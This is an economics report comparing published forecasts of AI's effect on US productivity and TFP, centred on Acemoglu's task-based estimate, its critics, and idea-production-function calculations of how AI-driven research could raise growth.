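Economists at the OECD have produced several estimates with a formula of this type. The first, *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth. A later version, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), explains the inputs in more detail and replaces the profitability filter with a forecast of the share of firms that will use AI routinely in their core business. In the United States, that share reaches 30 percent by 2034 if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, and about 60 percent if it spreads as fast as mobile phones.

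The OECD economists assume an average gain of 30 percent on exposed tasks, close to Acemoglu's 27 percent, but do not multiply it by labour's share of costs. They reason that someone who finishes a job sooner also frees the desk and the computer. Acemoglu does multiply by labour's share, because he counts only the saved labour. Without that step, his estimate would nearly double, to 1.2 percent.

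Filippucci, Gal and Schief also allow for a drag that economists call the Baumol effect. If AI makes finance and software much cheaper but customers want only a little more of them, spending shifts towards activities that AI barely improves, such as construction, and overall productivity growth slows. Their latest paper, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models 65 American industries and finds gains of up to 0.9 percentage points a year. The drag is small if demand responds enough to prices, or if workers and capital can move freely between industries.

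Arnon's Penn Wharton forecast starts from the 23 percent filter but lets AI improve and spread over time. Labour savings rise from 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades, and the affected share of GDP grows from just under 10 to about 15 percent. The boost to TFP growth peaks at about 0.2 points a year in the early 2030s and then fades. The forecast's gain of 1.5 percent by 2035 is much closer to Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario than to their substantial one, where they place it.

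Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at the bank Goldman Sachs estimate in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023) that AI could do a quarter of current work, without testing whether it would pay on each task. In their estimate, output rises because workers use the time they save productively and because those who lose their jobs eventually find others, many in new occupations. The report's well-known figure of nearly 1.5 points a year applies to the ten years after AI comes into widespread use, and the report gives no date for that. Goldman's forecasts for particular years are lower. Nathan and Grimberg (2024), in *Gen AI*, report forecasts of a 9 percent rise in productivity and a 6.1 percent rise in GDP over the next decade, and Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* forecasts that AI will add 0.4 points to annual US growth by 2034.

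The table lists these forecasts. For the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, it gives only Korinek and colleagues' comparison, which concerns size alone.

| Forecast | Estimate | Unit | Horizon | Faster discovery counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66% in total | US TFP | 10 years | No |
| Penn Wharton (Arnon) | 1.5% in total | US TFP and GDP | By 2035 | No |
| OECD, 2024 (Filippucci and colleagues) | 0.25–0.6 points a year | US TFP | 10 years | No |
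| OECD, 2025 (Filippucci and colleagues) | 0.4–1.3 points a year | US and UK labour productivity | 10 years | No |
| OECD economists, 2026 (Filippucci and colleagues) | Up to 0.9 points a year | US TFP | 10 years | No |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 points a year | TFP | 10 years | No |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 (Hatzius and colleagues) | Just under 1.5 points a year | US labour productivity | 10 years after widespread adoption | No |
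| Goldman Sachs, 2024 (Nathan and Grimberg) | 9% in total (GDP: 6.1%) | US productivity | 10 years | No |
| McKinsey, 2023 | Similar to Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Labour productivity | – | – |

Labour productivity, or output per worker or per hour, rises with extra capital just as GDP does. In the 2024 OECD forecast, 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth correspond to 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. Official forecasters remain near the bottom of the range. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares forecasts for the US Congress, expects AI to add 0.1 points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, according to Third Way's *How will AI impact the federal budget*.

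### The analogy with electricity and computers

Aghion and Bunel check their estimate with a second method that does not use the task formula. They look at how much productivity growth rose when earlier technologies spread, and assume that AI will raise it by a similar amount. In Europe, labour productivity grew by 1.8 percent a year from 1899 to 1913 and by 3.1 percent from 1921 to 1932, as factories electrified. In the United States, it grew by 1.4 percent a year from 1984 to 1995 and by 2.2 percent from 1996 to 2007, as computers and the internet spread. These increases give them a range of 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year for AI.

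In both cases growth later fell back, and Aghion and Bunel expect the same to happen with AI. They also expect a delay, because electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity. Early factories ran all their machines from one long rotating shaft, so the machines had to stand where the shaft could reach them. In the 1910s, small electric motors let managers arrange the machines in the order of the work instead, which led to the assembly line. Aghion and Bunel date modern machine learning to the 1990s, so on the same schedule its gains are due about now.

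If TFP and labour productivity growth differ in the same proportion as in the OECD forecast, 0.8 to 1.3 points of labour productivity growth corresponds to roughly 0.5 to 0.85 points of TFP growth, a range that includes Aghion and Bunel's 0.68. This agreement supports their estimate only weakly, because they chose two of the most successful technologies in history and credited each with the entire rise in growth. The historical figures also include the effects of later inventions such as the assembly line, which the task formula leaves out.

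### Which of the 2024 inputs have aged

Acemoglu's 20 percent exposure figure now looks too low for a ten-year forecast. It leaves out the middle category and relies on 2023 ratings of what language models could do. Korinek and colleagues cite a measure of how people actually use Anthropic's assistant, Claude, at work. By late 2025, tasks with significant use took up about 14 percent of working time across all occupations and 22 percent in cognitive ones. The measure excludes other companies' assistants and gives only half weight to tasks where Claude helps a person instead of doing the work.

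The evidence on adoption is less clear. In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms, which employed 32 percent of workers, used AI. But most of them used it for few tasks and only some of the time, so Korinek and colleagues set the diffusion share at 10 percent for mid-2026. Since 14 percent of tasks are affected, this means AI was involved in about 1.4 percent of all work, while Acemoglu expects 4.6 percent within ten years. This gap is the best argument for keeping his inputs low, but use would only have to a little more than triple in about eight years to reach his figure. Arnon finds that the share of workers using personal computers, the internet and similar technologies reached 40 to 50 percent in the first decade.

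Of the formula's inputs, the 27 percent saving has held up best. Arnon finds an average of about 25 percent across seven studies, and the gains that Korinek and colleagues assume for mid-2026 correspond to savings of 26 to 36 percent. An estimate from people's conversations with Claude implies savings of about 80 percent, but the field trials do not support savings that large. With the mid-2026 inputs, the formula implies that AI has already raised TFP by 0.25 to 0.4 percent, around half of Acemoglu's ten-year total, though this gain is calculated rather than measured.

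Acemoglu defended his low inputs in an interview with Nathan and Grimberg, arguing that much work in transport, manufacturing and mining requires contact with the physical world and that small firms will adopt AI slowly. Both points still hold. He also doubted that more data and computing power would soon make models much better at open-ended work. That now looks wrong, because in Merali's experiment, models with more computing power behind them did clearly better on their own at analysis and report writing.

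The inputs depend on one another, which is a further reason for caution. Experimenters tend to choose tasks that suit AI, such as writing, coding and answering customers' questions. A broader definition of exposure includes work that suits AI less, so the average saving should fall as the exposed share rises. Aghion and Bunel instead combine the widest exposure with a saving from three of the most favourable cases. A more cautious combination would use Arnon's 40 percent for exposure, the OECD's 30 percent saving and Acemoglu's labour share. This gives a TFP gain over ten years of 1.5 percent if firms use AI on 23 percent of exposed work, and 3.2 percent if they use it on half.

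## How the task formula values research work

The task formula omits AI's effect on discovery, even with larger inputs. It values a chemist's hour at its cost, just as it does an accountant's, so even Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 6.8 percent counts research only at its cost. Acemoglu's paper leaves out the rest in two ways that critics often conflate. He explicitly sets aside the possibility that AI will change how science works. The formula also has no term for additional ideas, so it would miss most of their value even if he had assumed that AI would help every scientist in the country.

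### The stated exclusion of science

In the introduction to *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu accepts that AI could have revolutionary effects by changing how science is done, and mentions work by Google's subsidiary DeepMind on protein folding and new crystal structures. He leaves such effects out because, he writes, large advances of this kind "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame", and adds that many current discussions concern automation and help for workers. His conclusion considers the most extreme possibility, that AI quickly transforms every part of the economy. He cannot rule this out but sees no evidence of it so far, and cites a 2021 study by the economist William Nordhaus, which predates ChatGPT. The paper contains no other argument about timing.

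Economists already had models of this channel when he wrote. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones had modeled what happens when AI automates the production of new ideas as well as goods. Benjamin Jones, one of the three, illustrates the difference with travel in his talk *AI in Research & Development*. A jet now takes less than five hours for a trip that used to take far longer, because people found new ways of doing things rather than doing more of what they already knew. If AI had made the jet engineers' drawings cheaper, the task formula would count the savings on the drawings but not the shorter journeys.

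### Cheaper research as money saved

Researchers' wages are part of the national wage bill, and the database behind Acemoglu's exposure figure lists their tasks along with everyone else's. His 0.66 percent therefore already includes something for cheaper research. Research spending is about 3.5 percent of GDP. If AI affects research as much as it affects the average kind of work, it reaches 4.6 percent of that spending and lowers the cost of the affected part by 14.4 percent:

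0.035 × 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.00023

That is about 0.02 percent of GDP, a thirtieth of his total.

If AI cut the cost of all research by 14.4 percent, the formula would give an increase in the level of GDP of 0.035 × 0.144, or 0.5 percent. That is about $146 billion a year in a $29 trillion economy.

A drug company that spends $100 million a year on research could now run the same projects for $85.6 million and pay the remaining $14.4 million to its owners, or it could keep spending $100 million and run about 17 percent more projects. The formula values both choices at roughly $14.4 million, because the envelope argument behind Hulten's theorem implies that one more dollar of research is worth one dollar.

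That is reasonable for contract reviews, since the client who pays for a review gets nearly all the benefit, but much less reasonable for research. The extra projects might produce a drug that extends many lives and that other companies copy and improve, and the company would collect only part of the drug's value.

### Private and social returns

Hulten's theorem requires an efficient economy, in which the price of each thing matches its value to society. Research does not meet this requirement, for reasons central to the economist Paul Romer's 1990 growth model. If a town doubles its ovens, flour and bakers, it can bake twice as much bread with the same recipes. If its recipes improve too, output more than doubles. Production that depends on ideas therefore has increasing returns to scale, while the theorem assumes constant returns.

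Perfect competition pushes the price of anything down to the cost of supplying one more unit. Using an idea one more time costs nothing, so its price would fall to zero and nobody could recover the cost of inventing it. Commercial inventors therefore need some monopoly power, from patents or secrecy, and even a patent doesn't let them charge later inventors for learning from their work.

Research can also be worth less to society than to the firm that pays for it. A company may profit from a slightly better product mainly by taking customers from a rival. Two laboratories may spend money racing to the same result, and easy discoveries made today leave harder ones for later. In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Jones and Summers (2022) avoid measuring these effects separately by looking at the whole economy. GDP per person reflects the gains of imitators as well as the losses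 of rivals, and total research spending includes failed projects.

They imagine that a country stops all research for one year and then resumes exactly where it left off. It saves one year's research spending, which has averaged about 2.7 percent of GDP in the United States. But it now reaches every later level of income a year late, so in each future year it is poorer by one year's growth, or 1.8 percent. The benefit of a dollar of research, ρ (rho), is the value today of that permanent 1.8 percent divided by the cost:

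ρ = (g/r) / (x/y) = (0.018/0.05) / 0.027 = 13.3

Here g is the growth rate, x/y is the share of GDP that goes to research, and r is the discount rate, the percentage of its value that a benefit loses for each year of delay. On average, a dollar of research yields $13.30 of benefits in today's money, equivalent to an annual return of 67 percent. The result depends heavily on the discount rate, and falls to $6.70 at a rate of 10 percent.

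This calculation assumes that formal research causes all growth in income per person and that the benefits of that research arrive immediately. Jones and Summers relax each assumption in turn.

| Assumption | Benefit per dollar | Annual return |
|---|---|---|
| Research causes all growth, with no delay | $13.30 | 67% |
| Benefits start after 6.5 years | $9.60 | 20% |
| Benefits start after 20 years | $4.90 | 11% |
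| Costs include business investment in new capital | $5.30 | 27% |
| Costs include all the extra capital per person | $4.00 | 20% |

The last two rows account for the many ideas that are useful only inside new equipment. A better design for a microprocessor does nothing for productivity until someone builds the chip. Firms in a European survey attributed 55 percent of their innovation costs to research, with most of the rest going on equipment and software. Other adjustments would raise the returns, because GDP statistics miss some improvements in products and most improvements in health, and American research also benefits people in other countries.

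A firm that manages its research budget well expects the last dollar it spends to earn back about a dollar, after allowing for the delay and the cost of money. Society's return of $4 to $13 is far higher, mainly because of spillovers. But the comparison is imperfect because $4 to $13 is an average return. Firms presumably start with their most promising projects, so an extra dollar may achieve less than the average one. Jones and Summers therefore treat the return on additional research as a separate question.

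If AI made all research 14.4 percent cheaper and laboratories spent the savings on more research, the task formula would count only the savings, worth 0.5 percent of GDP each year. At an average return of $4 to $13.30 per dollar, each year's extra research would eventually produce benefits worth roughly 2.0 to 6.7 percent of a year's GDP. With Acemoglu's own inputs, the saving on research is only 0.023 percent of GDP, and even at the highest return it would produce benefits worth only about 0.3 percent. Valuing research at its social return therefore greatly changes the forecast only if AI can do, or speed up, a much larger part of research than he assumes for work in general.

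### Accumulation and large changes

Acemoglu's model is static, so it has no later years in which engineers could use and build on this year's discovery. In a footnote, he points to an earlier paper with Pascual Restrepo that includes investment and lets technology respond to economic incentives, and he writes that such extensions would not materially change his results. That is plausible for the savings he counts. But although firms in such a model can choose what kind of technology to develop, the footnote mentions no extension in which AI does the developing and so increases the total amount of research.

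Hulten's theorem also holds only for small changes. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) compares Walmart with electricity production. Each has sales of roughly 4 percent of US GDP, so the theorem gives them the same weight. Yet a severe cut in electricity would do far more damage than the same cut at Walmart. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, dropping the assumption of small changes raises the estimated loss of world output from 0.23 to 0.61 percent.

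The same correction may well reduce the gain from a boom in research. Industries mostly complement one another, as electricity complements nearly everything else. Baqaee and Farhi find that, under these conditions, large losses do more harm than the theorem predicts and large gains do less good. They estimate that the Baumol effect, which arises from this complementarity, reduced the total growth of American TFP between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points. When activities are close substitutes, large gains do more good than the theorem predicts and large losses do less harm.

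Suppose research is an ordinary task that accounts for 3.5 percent of spending, and AI makes it ten times as productive. Hulten's theorem, in the logarithmic form that suits large changes, predicts that output would rise by 8.4 percent. With Acemoglu's elasticity of 0.5, the exact gain is only 5.0 percent, because buyers want little more research when it becomes cheaper, and its share of spending falls to about 1 percent. With an elasticity of 2, the gain is 31.5 percent, because buyers want much more research.

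At the lower elasticity, even free research would raise output by no more than 7.4 percent, so dropping the small-change approximation does not by itself make the task model predict explosive growth. Baqaee and Farhi's analysis applies to efficient economies, so it does not correct for spillovers either. Spillovers and the accumulation of ideas are the more important reasons why the formula undervalues research.

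### Tabarrok's critique

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that Acemoglu claims to cover the macroeconomics of AI and then leaves out the channels that matter most. Tabarrok considers the multiplication itself a good starting point, but he objects that Acemoglu lists four channels, counts two of them and gives little reason for ignoring the others.

One of the missing channels is the deepening of automation, which means machines getting better at work they already do. Tabarrok believes this can have huge effects, because he attributes most of the growth of the second industrial revolution to it. Electricity, machine tools and cheaper steel improved processes that factories had already mechanised, and American growth was faster than at any other time. Acemoglu argues that AI affects different tasks from earlier machines. Tabarrok replies that developers already use the same underlying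 technology, the transformer, to train robots, operate self-driving cars and detect credit card fraud. These examples weaken Acemoglu's argument considerably. Tabarrok's historical claim is more open to dispute, since Acemoglu credits electricity with important gains from new tasks and products.

Tabarrok also objects that the only new tasks Acemoglu puts numbers on are harmful ones. He finds no argument that AI's harms will resemble those of social media, or that bad new tasks will outweigh good ones. He acknowledges that the harms do not enter the final estimate of 0.66 percent. Acemoglu does give a reason for expecting few good new tasks, but it is based on the current priorities of AI companies, which could change quickly.

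Tabarrok considers the omission of science the most serious one, because he thinks this channel probably has the largest potential effect. Research produces tools that speed up further research, and he believes this loop could quickly lead to runaway growth. He thinks even a milder change, in which more fields make progress with methods that need a lot of computing power, could double productivity growth. He argues that a paper with such broad claims needs more than a single sentence to justify excluding these effects. He is almost right about the length, since the paper adds only the short remark in its conclusion. But he does not calculate the size of either effect, so his ranking of the channels needs support from growth models.

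Tabarrok's last objection is that Acemoglu takes evidence on existing tasks, from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and applies it to a whole decade. He asks how many exposure ratings from 2018 would have included graphic design or creative writing, which were near the top of such lists a few years later. This objection has held up well, because the measured use of AI at work has widened so much since 2023.

Tabarrok says he would think the paper pretty good if its title referred only to cost savings from automation. A narrower title would deal with the exclusion of science but not change how the formula values research. Answering his criticism by adding all research to the affected tasks would raise the estimate by half a percent of GDP at Acemoglu's rate of saving, but the estimate would still leave out new ideas.

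### The published discussions

Two economists discussed the paper at the conference where Acemoglu presented it in April 2024, and *Economic Policy* later printed their comments. One of them, Hémous (2025), asks how AI affects tasks that machines already perform, which is the channel Tabarrok wanted included. He also asks how AI affects the "innovation production function", another name for the idea production function, the equation that gives the rate of new ideas from the amount of research and the ideas already found. Acemoglu's model has no such equation. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, a presentation based on work with Ajay Agrawal and John McHale, traces economists' disagreement about AI and scientific discovery to different assumptions about this function.

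Cœuré focused mostly on what could make the gains smaller than Acemoglu's estimate. He did not discuss automated research, but some of his remarks about the AI industry are relevant to the formula. Developing a large model has high fixed costs, and a company that collects more data can train better models, so the industry has increasing returns to scale and a few dominant companies. Such an industry does not meet the theorem's conditions of competitive markets and constant returns, but one cannot tell from the formula whether the resulting estimate is too high or too low.

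Cœuré also expected generative AI to affect who can use data. Economists usually treat data, like ideas, as nonrival. He suggested that exclusive contracts and private collections could close a large body of content to outsiders, even though it would still be nonrival. If companies likewise kept more of the discoveries they make with AI secret, or used them only in their own products, spillovers from research would be smaller than the historical averages of Jones and Summers suggest.

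### Scope and the ten-year horizon

The best defence of Acemoglu's paper is that he states its limits. In the abstract, he makes the result conditional on AI working through cost savings and productivity improvements in individual tasks. He excludes changes in science in the introduction, and in the conclusion he warns against inferring that AI has no major benefits. An economist can sensibly estimate the channels for which experiments exist and leave out another for which there was hardly any evidence in early 2024.

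This defence fits the body of the paper better than its headline result. The abstract gives the limit of 0.66 percent over ten years without mentioning science. In the conclusion, Acemoglu predicts modest TFP effects from "AI advances within the next 10 years" without repeating the exclusion. Someone who reads only those passages could easily take 0.66 percent as the limit on all of AI's potential effects on productivity.

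The ten-year horizon is a stronger argument, because discoveries take time to affect production. For their middle estimate, Jones and Summers assume a delay of three years for product development, six for applied research and twenty for basic research. If AI helped a physicist make a fundamental discovery in 2024, most of the economic benefit would arrive after 2034, outside Acemoglu's window. But about two thirds of American research spending goes to development, and with a three-year delay, development work from the first seven years of the decade would affect production before the decade ended. The horizon is therefore a weak reason to leave out faster engineering, though it is a good reason to leave out breakthroughs in fundamental science.

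### Acemoglu's later statements

Acemoglu still expects the largest gains to come from new tasks. In a June interview with Fortune (2026), he argued that AI would make a real difference by letting workers do things they could not do before, which he called "the real pathway to true human complementarity". In his view, doing existing work faster would not be enough. He compared this with podcasts, which greatly expanded the demand for news.

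The following month Acemoglu joined more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, in an open letter. According to AP, the letter warns that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that the resulting transformation could be "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, *We Must Act Now* (2026), he describes "the urgent need to redirect AI so that its risks are minimized" and it benefits workers and society.

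The letter has the same time horizon as his estimate and describes a possibility the estimate leaves out. The two are compatible because the letter describes only what AI may do and does not forecast productivity. His comment is also about the direction of AI development, a concern already raised in the 2024 paper.

A prediction Acemoglu made at the same time is harder to fit with his original inputs. *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) reports that he considers 10 percent job displacement within the next decade likely, while his calculation has AI affecting tasks worth 4.6 percent of GDP. Jobs and tasks are different units, but if AI affected tasks worth 10 percent of GDP with the same average saving, the formula would give a TFP gain of about 1.4 percent, more than twice his limit.

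In October Acemoglu posted a series of questions about AI on Twitter, which Gans (2026) collected with his own replies in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. In the first, Acemoglu wrote that there is "no doubt that current AI models have impressive capabilities", but suggested that the laboratories may be creating "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence". He argued that intelligence is more than autonomous pursuit of a goal.

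Acemoglu does not discuss AI in science in any of these remarks, nor does he withdraw his 2024 judgement about it. The MIT Stone Center, which he co-directs, updated its web page on productivity forecasts in November 2026. The page still attributes the gap between his estimate and Aghion and Bunel's to the inputs they used in the same formula.

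## How more research effort becomes productivity

Growth economists use the idea production function, an equation the task model lacks, to convert research into productivity. Its result depends mainly on how much AI increases research. If research stays 8 percent above its normal path for ten years, TFP rises by about as much as in Acemoglu's whole estimate, and the gain is about ten times as large if research doubles.

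### The idea production function

The equation is

new ideas per year = ν × R^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of ideas already found. Economists cannot count ideas, so they measure the stock by its effect on productivity. In the version used below, A rises by 1 percent when new knowledge makes workers 1 percent more productive. R is effective research input, the total work of people, machines and AI in common units, and ν (nu) is a constant that sets the scale.

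The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the output of ideas rises when more research goes on at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling research doubles the number of ideas. If λ is 0.5, doubling research produces only 41 percent more ideas, perhaps because several drug companies test the same molecule.

The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. Some discoveries make the search easier, as the microscope did for biologists, and this raises φ. But researchers also tend to find the easy ideas first, which lowers φ. Economists call this "fishing out", after a lake where the remaining fish are the hardest to catch. φ is the net result of both effects, and it can be negative.

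Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas:

growth of ideas = ν × R^λ / A^(1 − φ)

If φ is 1, as in Romer's 1990 model, the stock of ideas drops out of the right-hand side. A constant number of researchers then sustains a constant growth rate, and doubling their number permanently doubles that rate. If φ is below 1, a larger stock makes the same percentage growth harder to achieve, even when past discoveries help researchers make new ones, because increasing a larger stock by 1 percent requires more new ideas.

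### Why extra research gives a level effect

Suppose that research input doubles and then stays at twice the level it would otherwise have had. With λ equal to 1, growth doubles at first. But the stock of ideas is now rising faster than before, and if φ is below 1, each further percentage of growth takes more effort. Growth keeps slowing until A^(1 − φ) has risen by the same factor as R^λ. It is then back at its old rate, while the stock of ideas is permanently larger by a factor of

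2^(λ/(1 − φ))

The table shows this process with Korinek and colleagues' values, λ = 1 and 1 − φ = 2.86. Without the extra research, TFP would grow by 1 percent a year.

| Time since research doubled | TFP growth per year | TFP above its old path | The same if φ were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 years | 1.4% | 7% | 11% |
| 30 years | 1.1% | 13% | 35% |
| Eventually | 1.0% | 16% | No limit |

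The two theories differ greatly in the long run, but over ten years they give 7 and 11 percent. A ten-year forecast therefore depends much less on which theory is used than on whether AI doubles research effort or raises it by a few percent.

When φ is below 1, steady growth requires research to keep growing. The long-run relationship is

growth of ideas = λ × growth of research / (1 − φ)

In the past, research grew because populations grew and countries employed a rising share of their people in it. The "semi" in semi-endogenous refers to this dependence on something outside the model, usually population growth.

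### The evidence that ideas get harder to find

The usual value of φ comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which defines research productivity as a growth rate divided by the number of effective researchers. That number is research spending divided by the average income of college-educated men, or how many such men the money could have hired. The measure therefore includes spending on laboratory equipment and gives less weight to less talented researchers, who earn less.

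"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares TFP growth across the whole American economy in each decade with investment in research and other intellectual products, such as software and films. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold while TFP growth has fallen by a little under half, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. It has halved about every 13 years, which means the country would have had to double its research effort that often to keep growth constant.

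The national figures could be misleading if a growing economy spreads its researchers over more products, because the number of researchers per product, and what each one achieves, might then be constant. Bloom and colleagues therefore look at narrower fields. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a steady 35 percent a year, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Their most conservative count gives a factor of 8.

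They find similar declines for corn, soybeans and wheat, though one of their two measures for cotton shows a slight improvement. In breast cancer research, each published clinical trial was associated with about 16 years of life saved per 100,000 people in the mid-1980s, and with less than one by 2006. But research productivity in that field had risen in the decade before the mid-1980s, so ideas may get easier to find for a while before they get harder to find. Research productivity also fell at more than 85 percent of the listed companies in the sample.

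The version Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) published in the *American Economic Review* reaches the same conclusion. Korinek and colleagues take a value of 3.1 for 1 − φ from it, compared with 3.4 in the 2017 paper.

Fields differ widely around these averages. In the 2017 paper, 1 − φ is only 0.2 for computer chips but as high as 7.2 for corn. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because research effort grew so fast, even though the field is much further from exhaustion than the rest of the economy. At 0.2, doubling the research on chips would eventually raise their density by a factor of 2^(1/0.2), or 32. At the economy-wide value of 3.4, doubling all research would eventually raise TFP by 23 percent. An AI system that sped up only a few fields could therefore have a much larger or smaller effect than an estimate based on the average.

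Bloom and colleagues also mention other explanations for the decline. Established companies may be spending more on research that protects their market position, or a fall in publicly funded basic research may have made applied research less fruitful. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes their conclusion and cites a growing body of contrary evidence. If the decline comes from how companies and governments organise research rather than from a shortage of good ideas, extra research by AI could achieve more than these estimates imply.

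### Research in the 2030 scenarios

Korinek and colleagues put this equation into the model behind their modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for 2030. They assume that the country's research spending rises from 3.5 percent of GDP in 2024 to 4.1 percent in 2030, with or without AI. The share rises because research has to grow by about 4.8 percent a year to keep TFP growing by 1 percent, while GDP without AI grows by only 2 percent.

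That assumption alone has a sizable effect. If the share instead stayed at 3.5 percent for ten years, then by the same equation TFP would be about 1.1 percent lower at the end. Some of the first benefits of AI in research might therefore only offset a slowdown that would otherwise occur.

Since AI does not change the research share, it raises the research budget by the same percentage as GDP. In the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32 percent higher than without AI, or 0.28 in logarithms, and so is research input. The long-run effect on the stock of ideas is

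0.28 × λ/(1 − φ) = 0.28 / 2.86 = 0.098

or about 10 percent. By 2030, however, the stock is only 0.6 percent larger. It is 0.2 percent larger in the substantial scenario and 0.07 percent in the modest one.

The effect is so small partly because the extra research acts on a low growth rate. In the paper's example, a 5 percent rise in GDP raises TFP growth from 1.00 to at most 1.05 percent a year. The effect is also small because most of the extra GDP in the extreme scenario arrives after 2027, which leaves only two or three years for the larger research budget to produce anything. Growth in the stock of ideas rises from 1.67 to 2.02 percent a year, but the gains have barely begun to accumulate by 2030.

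Ideas in this model make labour more productive. Labour earns 60 percent of income, so 0.6 percent more ideas raises TFP by only about 0.4 percent. Almost all of the 13.4 percent TFP gain in the extreme scenario therefore comes from cheaper tasks.

Korinek and colleagues call this finding surprising because discovery hardly speeds up even when AI does almost half of all cognitive work. They treat it as a likely lower bound because research in their model makes people more productive at everything they do but does not automate any of their work or improve AI. Any effect of AI improving AI appears only in the savings per task that they choose for each scenario. The model therefore cannot produce the explosive growth that some models of research feedback predict.

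Anthropic, which published an interactive version of the model, says more than one economist who read a draft thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. The authors agree that many of the reviewers' criticisms are limitations of the model.

The model's treatment of research supports this objection. In the model, each research dollar buys the same mix of goods and services that the whole economy produces. AI therefore helps research exactly as much as it helps the average activity, and physical work limits the gains in both. Much real research consists of reading, calculating, programming and writing, which AI affects far more than it affects construction or cleaning. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of all labour tasks but 48 percent of those in cognitive occupations. The model also excludes the possibility that governments and firms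 would spend a larger share of GDP on research if AI made research more productive.

### What different increases in research would do

The same equation gives the effect of any other increase in research. Suppose AI makes research input U times what it would otherwise have been, from the first day and for ten years. The figures that follow were calculated for this report with Korinek and colleagues' equation and do not appear in their paper.

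With λ equal to 1, the quantity A^2.86 rises each year in proportion to that year's research. On the path without AI, it grows by 4.8 percent a year, so at the start of the decade it is already 62 percent of what it will be at the end. Research during the decade adds the other 38 percent, and only this part is multiplied by U. The gain in TFP, in logarithms, is therefore

0.6 × (1/2.86) × ln(0.62 + 0.38 × U)

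where 0.6 is again labour's share of income.

When U is 2, the last bracket is 1.38 and its logarithm is 0.322. Multiplying by 0.6 and dividing by 2.86 gives 0.0675, which corresponds to a TFP gain of 7.0 percent.

The value of λ is uncertain, so the table also shows lower ones. Each lower λ has to be paired with a lower 1 − φ to match the historical record, in which research grew by 4.8 percent a year and ideas by 1.67 percent. If extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work, past increases in research were less effective than they looked, so ideas cannot have become harder to find as quickly as the original estimate implies. A λ of 0.5 therefore requires a 1 − φ of 1.43 instead of 2.86. The ratio of the two stays the same, so the long-run gain does too, but it takes longer to arrive.

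| Research input multiplied by | TFP gain after 10 years, λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 | Eventual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.007 | 0.06% | 0.04% | 0.03% | 0.15% |
| 1.08 | 0.63% | 0.50% | 0.35% | 1.6% |
| 1.17 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 3.3% |
| 1.32 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 5.4% | 3.6% | 16% |
| 10 | 37% | 28% | 17% | 62% |

The first row applies Acemoglu's inputs to research. If AI cuts the cost of 4.6 percent of research by 14.4 percent, and laboratories spend the savings on more research, they can do about 0.7 percent more of it. The resulting TFP gain of 0.06 percent would hardly change his estimate, so adding an idea production function to his model would not by itself have produced a large forecast. With Aghion and Bunel's more generous inputs, research would rise by about 7 percent and TFP by a further 0.6 percent, which is still small beside the 6.8 percent they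 expect from cheaper tasks.

An 8 percent increase in research costs less than 0.3 percent of GDP, yet over ten years it is worth about as much as all the savings Acemoglu counts. The 17 percent increase corresponds to a 14.4 percent cut in the cost of all research, which is worth 0.5 percent of GDP under the task formula. If laboratories spend the saving on more projects, TFP rises in this calculation by 1.3 percent after ten years and 3.3 percent in the long run.

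In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the research budget reaches 1.32 times its normal path in 2030. If research stayed that far above its normal path for a decade, the TFP gain would be 2.4 percent instead of 0.4 percent. The short horizon explains much of their small result, but even ten years at this level would add much less than the 13.4 percent that AI adds by 2030 in the same scenario.

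The larger forecasts require research to increase several times over, and each additional unit of research raises TFP by less than the one before. Doubling research from its normal level raises TFP by 7 percent, while a tenfold increase, which adds nine times as much research as doubling does, raises it by 37 percent.

### What these figures leave out

In this equation, discoveries raise productivity immediately. If they took 6.5 years to reach production, one of the delays that Jones and Summers consider, only research from the first 3.5 years would raise productivity within the decade. Doubling research would then raise TFP by about 3 percent instead of 7. A gradual increase in research would also raise TFP by less than the table shows, and AI will not double every laboratory's work at once.

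The calculation attributes all TFP growth to research, including the part that comes from workers and capital moving to better firms. If research caused only half of that growth, every gain in the table would be roughly half as large. The United States also uses ideas from other countries, so increasing research only in American laboratories would raise productivity less than increasing it worldwide.

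The choice of units matters less. Bloom and colleagues measure research by the number of people it could employ, while Korinek and colleagues measure it in goods. As wages rise, the same quantity of goods pays for fewer researchers, so Korinek and colleagues adjust the estimate. In Bloom and colleagues' units, doubling research raises TFP by 7.9 percent over ten years, and multiplying it by ten raises TFP by 48 percent.

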